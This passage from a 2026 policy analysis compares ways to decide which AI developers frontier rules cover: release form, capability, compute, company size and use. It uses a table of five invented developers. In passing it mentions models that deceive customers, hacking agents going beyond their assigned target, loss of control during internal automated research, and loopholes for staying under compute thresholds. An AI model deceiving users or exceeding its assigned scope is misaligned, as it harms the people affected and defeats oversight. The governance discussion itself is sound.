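| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No reported exemption | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No reported exemption | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
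| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | No reported exemption; tests come before internal or external deployment | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | No reported exemption; approval comes before release | Announced December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models, with duties tiered by developer size in the July version | No reported exemption | Revised; not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Powerful hosted models from large developers | Left out, because the duty concerns hosted copies | Introduced in July; not passed |
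| Senate negotiators' draft | Most advanced capabilities | Not publicly known | No text published by mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | Publishing weights would not avoid the ban | Introduced in September; not passed |
| Open-source promotion bill | None; it supports adoption | Favours American models and publicises risks of Chinese ones | Advanced in September; not passed |
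| Manhattan Institute proposal | A laboratory's claim to antitrust protection | Scheduled publication after independent tests | Think-tank proposal |

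## Other ways to decide which developers are regulated

A law can ignore release form and still apply to only a few developers. It can depend on a model's abilities, the computing power used to train it, the developer's size, or how people use the model. Release form has one advantage over these triggers: anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights. But it shows only who controls the model after training. It doesn't show what the model can do or how the developer behaved during training, and a developer can change it by publishing the weights.

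### Measured capability

A capability trigger applies to any model that reaches a set score on tests, such as completing a certain share of simulated network attacks. It tracks cyber risk more closely than the other triggers do, because attackers want a model for its hacking ability.

The score can be fixed or relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses a relative definition, covering general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This would include the leading Chinese open-weight models, on recent estimates of how far they lag. The definition would miss a specialised system that had learned something dangerous but did badly on general tests, so the proposal suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

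Tests can also miss abilities, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for testing and often get only days. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding them brings legal duties. Such properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

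These problems are worse for loss of control, which has no agreed test. A law could require testing so that developers cannot avoid the duties by not testing, but it would then need another criterion for who has to test.

### Training compute

Training compute is the usual basis for deciding which developers to regulate. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that compute is attractive because it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and because it is relatively easy to define and measure. A high threshold also spares small developers, because training runs of that size cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

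In practice, officials depend on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

The threshold of 10^26 operations that US states use dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the threshold. She cites Epoch AI's projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a handful of systems could therefore cover hundreds by 2030, most of them well behind the frontier.

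A developer can also get a more capable model without crossing the line. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques:

- **Fine-tuning:** A developer trains a model to just below the threshold and then improves it with further training that the rule may not count. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute.
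- **Reuse:** An existing model helps to train a new one, through distillation for example, which can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times.
- **Expansion:** The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, saving 20% to 76%.
- **More computing per answer:** Spending 100 to 1,000 times more on running the model can usually replace about 99% of the training compute.

If reuse cuts the computing needed for training tenfold, a model that would have taken 5 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch could take 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. Extra computing per answer at that scale is too expensive for an ordinary chatbot, but an attacker after one valuable target might pay for it.

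OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed that the link between training compute and ability can weaken quickly. It gave better answers by spending longer on each question. Its smaller version beat many frontier models at coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to examine but are not enough on their own to regulate AI.

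Even counting the operations is contentious, because a rule must specify whether to include failed training runs, abandoned experiments and the computing used to generate artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computing a project uses, because narrower rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work.

A training-compute threshold also captures only part of the risk from automated research. A laboratory might run thousands of research agents for months without any single training run exceeding the threshold. Officials would have to look at the laboratory's total compute use, which is more a measure of the company than of any one model.

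### Large developers as the regulated unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Ball wrote it before joining the White House science office, and he now works at OpenAI. They would apply frontier rules to any developer with certain characteristics and regulate its activities as a whole. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the rule would cover a well-funded newcomer even if it had no record of such spending.

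They think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker because it keeps changing its models and how it runs them. A drug maker's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. US law therefore tends to regulate drugs one by one and banks as institutions.

The argument has several further parts:

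1. Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to spot a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee.
2. Models can be riskier together. One might be a skilled agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, while another has the knowledge but little skill.
3. Officials would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or running.
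4. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than models do, so the trigger would need fewer updates.
5. A high spending threshold spares start-ups and lets a government with few technical experts concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms.

The trigger does not determine how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but do not choose among them.

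One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none passed $1 billion. Supporters of the threshold reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. This reply is convincing about subsidiaries, but a company with a large cloud or advertising business could still argue for a long time about which of its costs are AI research.

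They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. They argue that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary because new risks would keep appearing at the frontier, but they admit they have no very good answer for everything behind it. They suggest investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure. The autumn's attacks with cheap DeepSeek models make this gap in the rules more serious than it looked in 2025, at least for hacking.

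Spending is also only a proxy, so the rule would cover a company that spent billions but built mediocre models. *Frontier AI Auditing* says any threshold will produce such errors and suggests letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions.

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to a later post by Ball, objects to treating AI as a single thing to govern when it has several layers that respond to different rules. Regulators could use a company-wide regime to regulate everything a large developer does, including products that pose no catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan would limit their regime to frontier risks, so whether this happened would depend largely on how tightly a legislature wrote that limit.

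### Large developers and closed developers

A closed-only rule would not separate large companies from small ones, although its supporters often have large companies in mind. In 2024 the US government listed Meta, Google and Microsoft among the developers that had published weights, alongside much smaller groups such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI. A start-up can also keep its weights private and sell access to its model, just as Anthropic does.

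A closed-only rule and an entity rule would cover overlapping sets of companies in late 2026 because the strongest models belong to a few rich companies that keep them closed. Some of those companies, such as OpenAI and Meta, also release open models. Under a closed-only rule, Meta would have duties for Muse Wonder but none for Muse Spark Open, even if the same staff had trained both on the same machines. An entity rule would cover Meta's conduct with both models.

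The difference also affects who would have to change their behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, whereas Meta, Mistral and xAI had worked with them less consistently. A closed-only rule would put the greatest burden on the two companies that already did the most voluntary testing.

### How people use a system

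A use trigger applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as controlling a power station or deciding who gets a loan. It applies regulation where harm occurs, and officials can check how AI is being used by inspecting the organisation that runs the system. Ramaswamy and Perault favour this approach, and Oktenli's proposal to test systems as they operate is similar. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks that regulating domestic applications is broadly feasible and already under way, but that regulating development at the global frontier is much harder.

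Rules based on how AI is used can easily become too broad. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its wording might have covered a business that advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the post. A general-purpose model can have millions of uses, and legislators cannot foresee most of them.

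A rule triggered by how AI is used can require a lawful security company to contain its hacking agents, but a criminal will ignore it. The rule also takes effect too late for dangers that arise in training, and customers would struggle to detect a model that deceives them. Legislators could partly address these problems by making automated AI research a regulated use. The rule would then apply inside AI laboratories, whether or not they planned to release anything.

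### Anthropic's threshold proposal

In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic proposed that developers test all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei wanted the tests to be used to determine whether publishing a model's weights adds risk and whether the developer can reduce it. He argued that testing would have to be global to work, and would have to include even the Chinese government. He thought China might take part because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

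The statement gave no threshold, but it welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia". This wording exempts weak models, which start-ups usually have, but it would not clearly exempt a start-up with a dangerous model.

Anthropic (2026) was more specific in the policy framework it published in June. A developer would fall under the rules only if it met both of these conditions:

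- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The June trigger therefore combines compute with company size, so it does not cover a small developer, however capable its model is. The framework mentions only that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A legislator who wanted to apply the July principle would have to write a different trigger from the one Anthropic drafted.

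The framework's coverage of loss of control goes beyond testing before release. It lists automated research among its four risks. Developers would publish a risk report every six months that includes any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version.

In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls a capability threshold that exempts smaller developers "the right structure". It expects such a threshold to be easier to justify in law than a rule based on openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable risk. But it notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of complying more easily than a small open-source team, and it does not want AI companies to set the thresholds alone. It also doubts that keeping weights closed achieves much in the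 long run against states, which can train their own models or steal someone else's.

The firm also cites the Hugging Face break-in, which is a good argument against relying on closed weights but a weak one against a proposal that would test closed models too.

Sacks and other critics who see regulatory capture have a stronger point about how officials would judge the results. Under the framework, officials could act against a model that posed a significant catastrophic risk as deployed, "even taking active safeguards into account". This wording would make it easier for closed models to pass. They would be treated differently because the risk really is different, but the rule would still favour Anthropic's business model.

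### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer opens a model in steps rather than choosing between open and closed. They argue that the developer should have to demonstrate safety before each step. At present, they point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A developer might first give vetted testers hosted access, then sell access to the public, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. Officials could also decide who may fine-tune a model or build products on it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing thresholds specify what developers should do as their models improve but hardly address who may obtain the resulting abilities. Tiers would specify who may obtain them, and could use the same tests as the thresholds.

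The arrangement suits cyber risk, since defenders could have a model for months before attackers could download it. It does much less about loss of control during training, because training happens before a model reaches even the lowest tier. It can also fail at an intermediate tier, as it did when LLaMA leaked.

Imposing tiers would have some drawbacks. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of a 2024 US government report, warns that restrictions could slow safety research and push investment and skilled people to more permissive countries. Tiers also need a criterion for which models they cover, or student projects would have to go through the same steps as frontier models.

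### The European Union's partial exemption

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if based abroad, appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

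To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that a licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Meta's "limited commercial terms" for Muse Spark Open might therefore not qualify.

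The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The open-source developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, as a closed developer of such a model must. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026, but developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

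Europe's rules have almost the opposite effect to the August framework in the United States. They relieve open-source developers of paperwork only when their models are weak, whereas the US exemption matters only for powerful models.

Europe's rule has gaps too. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute, far more than a hacker needs to remove its refusals. A model that a company keeps for its own use counts as on the market only in certain cases, such as when the company depends on it to provide a service to others. A laboratory that uses a model only for research might argue that the rules don't apply to it.

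### Marginal risk, the standard of 2024

The Biden administration considered how to treat open weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA based its approach on marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to the risks from existing technology, including closed models. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*, NTIA wanted government to consider intervening only when marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit".

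In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to determine either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, measure how long open models take to match closed ones, and prepare to act.

Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned NTIA's report, but much of the evidence NTIA called for now exists. AISI and CAISI measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, and both attackers and defenders have used open-weight models in real incidents. The evidence is therefore stronger for both the risks and the benefits that NTIA weighed in 2024, and it does not settle which are greater.

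The answer also depends on which alternative the model is compared with. GLM-5.2 adds little to the hacking ability of a criminal who already has DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it adds more for one whose only alternative is a closed model that refuses to help.

Marginal risk is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to restrict publication, but it is of little use for addressing loss of control inside a laboratory, which can happen before publication.

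### Five developers and five triggers

This section uses five invented developers as examples. One is a start-up that has altered a copy of a Chinese laboratory's model and sells access to the result as a security-testing agent. Another is a secretive company that sells older models but keeps its best one for research.

| | Closed laboratory | US open-weight developer | Chinese open-weight laboratory | Start-up | Secretive company |
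|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of its best model | Kept | Published | Published, six months behind | Kept, after altering a published model | Kept, with no outside access |
| Hacking tasks completed | 80% | 68% | 62% | 72% | 85% |
| AI research tasks completed | 70% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| Training operations | 5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^23 added | 3 × 10^26 |
| Yearly AI research spending | $20 billion | $3 billion | $700 million | $5 million | $12 billion |
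| What its agents do unsupervised | AI research | Neither research nor hacking | Neither research nor hacking | Test networks by attacking them | AI research |

Suppose that any developer under a rule must test, monitor and contain its systems from training onwards, so that only the trigger matters:

- **Release form:** The rule covers closed models.
- **Capability:** A score of 60% on hacking brings duties on cyber risk, and 60% on research brings duties on loss of control.
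- **Compute:** The rule covers models above 10^26 operations.
- **Size:** The rule covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.
- **Use:** The rule covers anyone whose agents do AI research or attack networks unsupervised.

The next table shows the risks for which each trigger catches each developer.

| Trigger | Closed laboratory | US open-weight developer | Chinese open-weight laboratory | Start-up | Secretive company |
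|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release form | Both | Neither | Neither | Both | Unclear |
| Capability | Both | Cyber | Cyber | Cyber | Both |
| Compute | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Size | Both | Both | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Use | Loss of control | Neither | Neither | Both | Loss of control |

For loss of control, the secretive company is the greatest worry. Release form is the only trigger that might miss it, because an unreleased model has no release form. To cover the company, the law would have to state that unreleased models count as closed. Size is the only trigger that would also impose loss-of-control duties on the US open-weight developer while it still holds the only copy of its model.

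The capability trigger misses one kind of loss of control. The start-up's agent scores too low on research for those duties to apply, but it is used to attack networks and could easily go beyond the target it was given. A use rule addresses this risk directly.

For cyber risk, every developer except the secretive company supplies hacking ability to others, and only the capability trigger covers all four. A trigger based on release form gives the strangest result, because it regulates a start-up that spends $5 million a year but exempts both the laboratory whose weights the start-up used and a US developer that spends 600 times as much. The start-up could escape the rule by publishing its agent.

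These results are sensitive to chance and to where officials set the threshold. If the hacking test has 50 tasks, a model that completes 62% of such tasks on average will score below 60% about one time in three, so the Chinese laboratory might escape regulation by chance. If officials raised the threshold to 70%, both open-weight developers would escape but the start-up would not, because its alterations added ten points to the score. US officials would also have limited power over the Chinese laboratory, since they would have to act through the websites and cloud companies that supply its model.

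The existing proposals would also divide the five developers differently. Europe would presume systemic risk from the closed laboratory and both open-weight developers, whose models exceed its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The threshold would not cover the start-up, which added only 0.25% to the original model's compute. Anthropic's June trigger would cover the closed laboratory, the US open-weight developer and the secretive company. It would not cover the start-up, and it would cover the Chinese laboratory only if that company earned more than $500 million a year from AI.

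A legislature can use more than one trigger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds combining compute with test results might improve on either alone. In this example, the law could use size to determine who must monitor internal research, and capability to determine which models need a test before release. Together, these triggers would cover every developer for cyber risk and the three largest for loss of control. A duty on whoever runs a hacking agent would close the gap left by the start-up, but it would also give companies a third definition to dispute.
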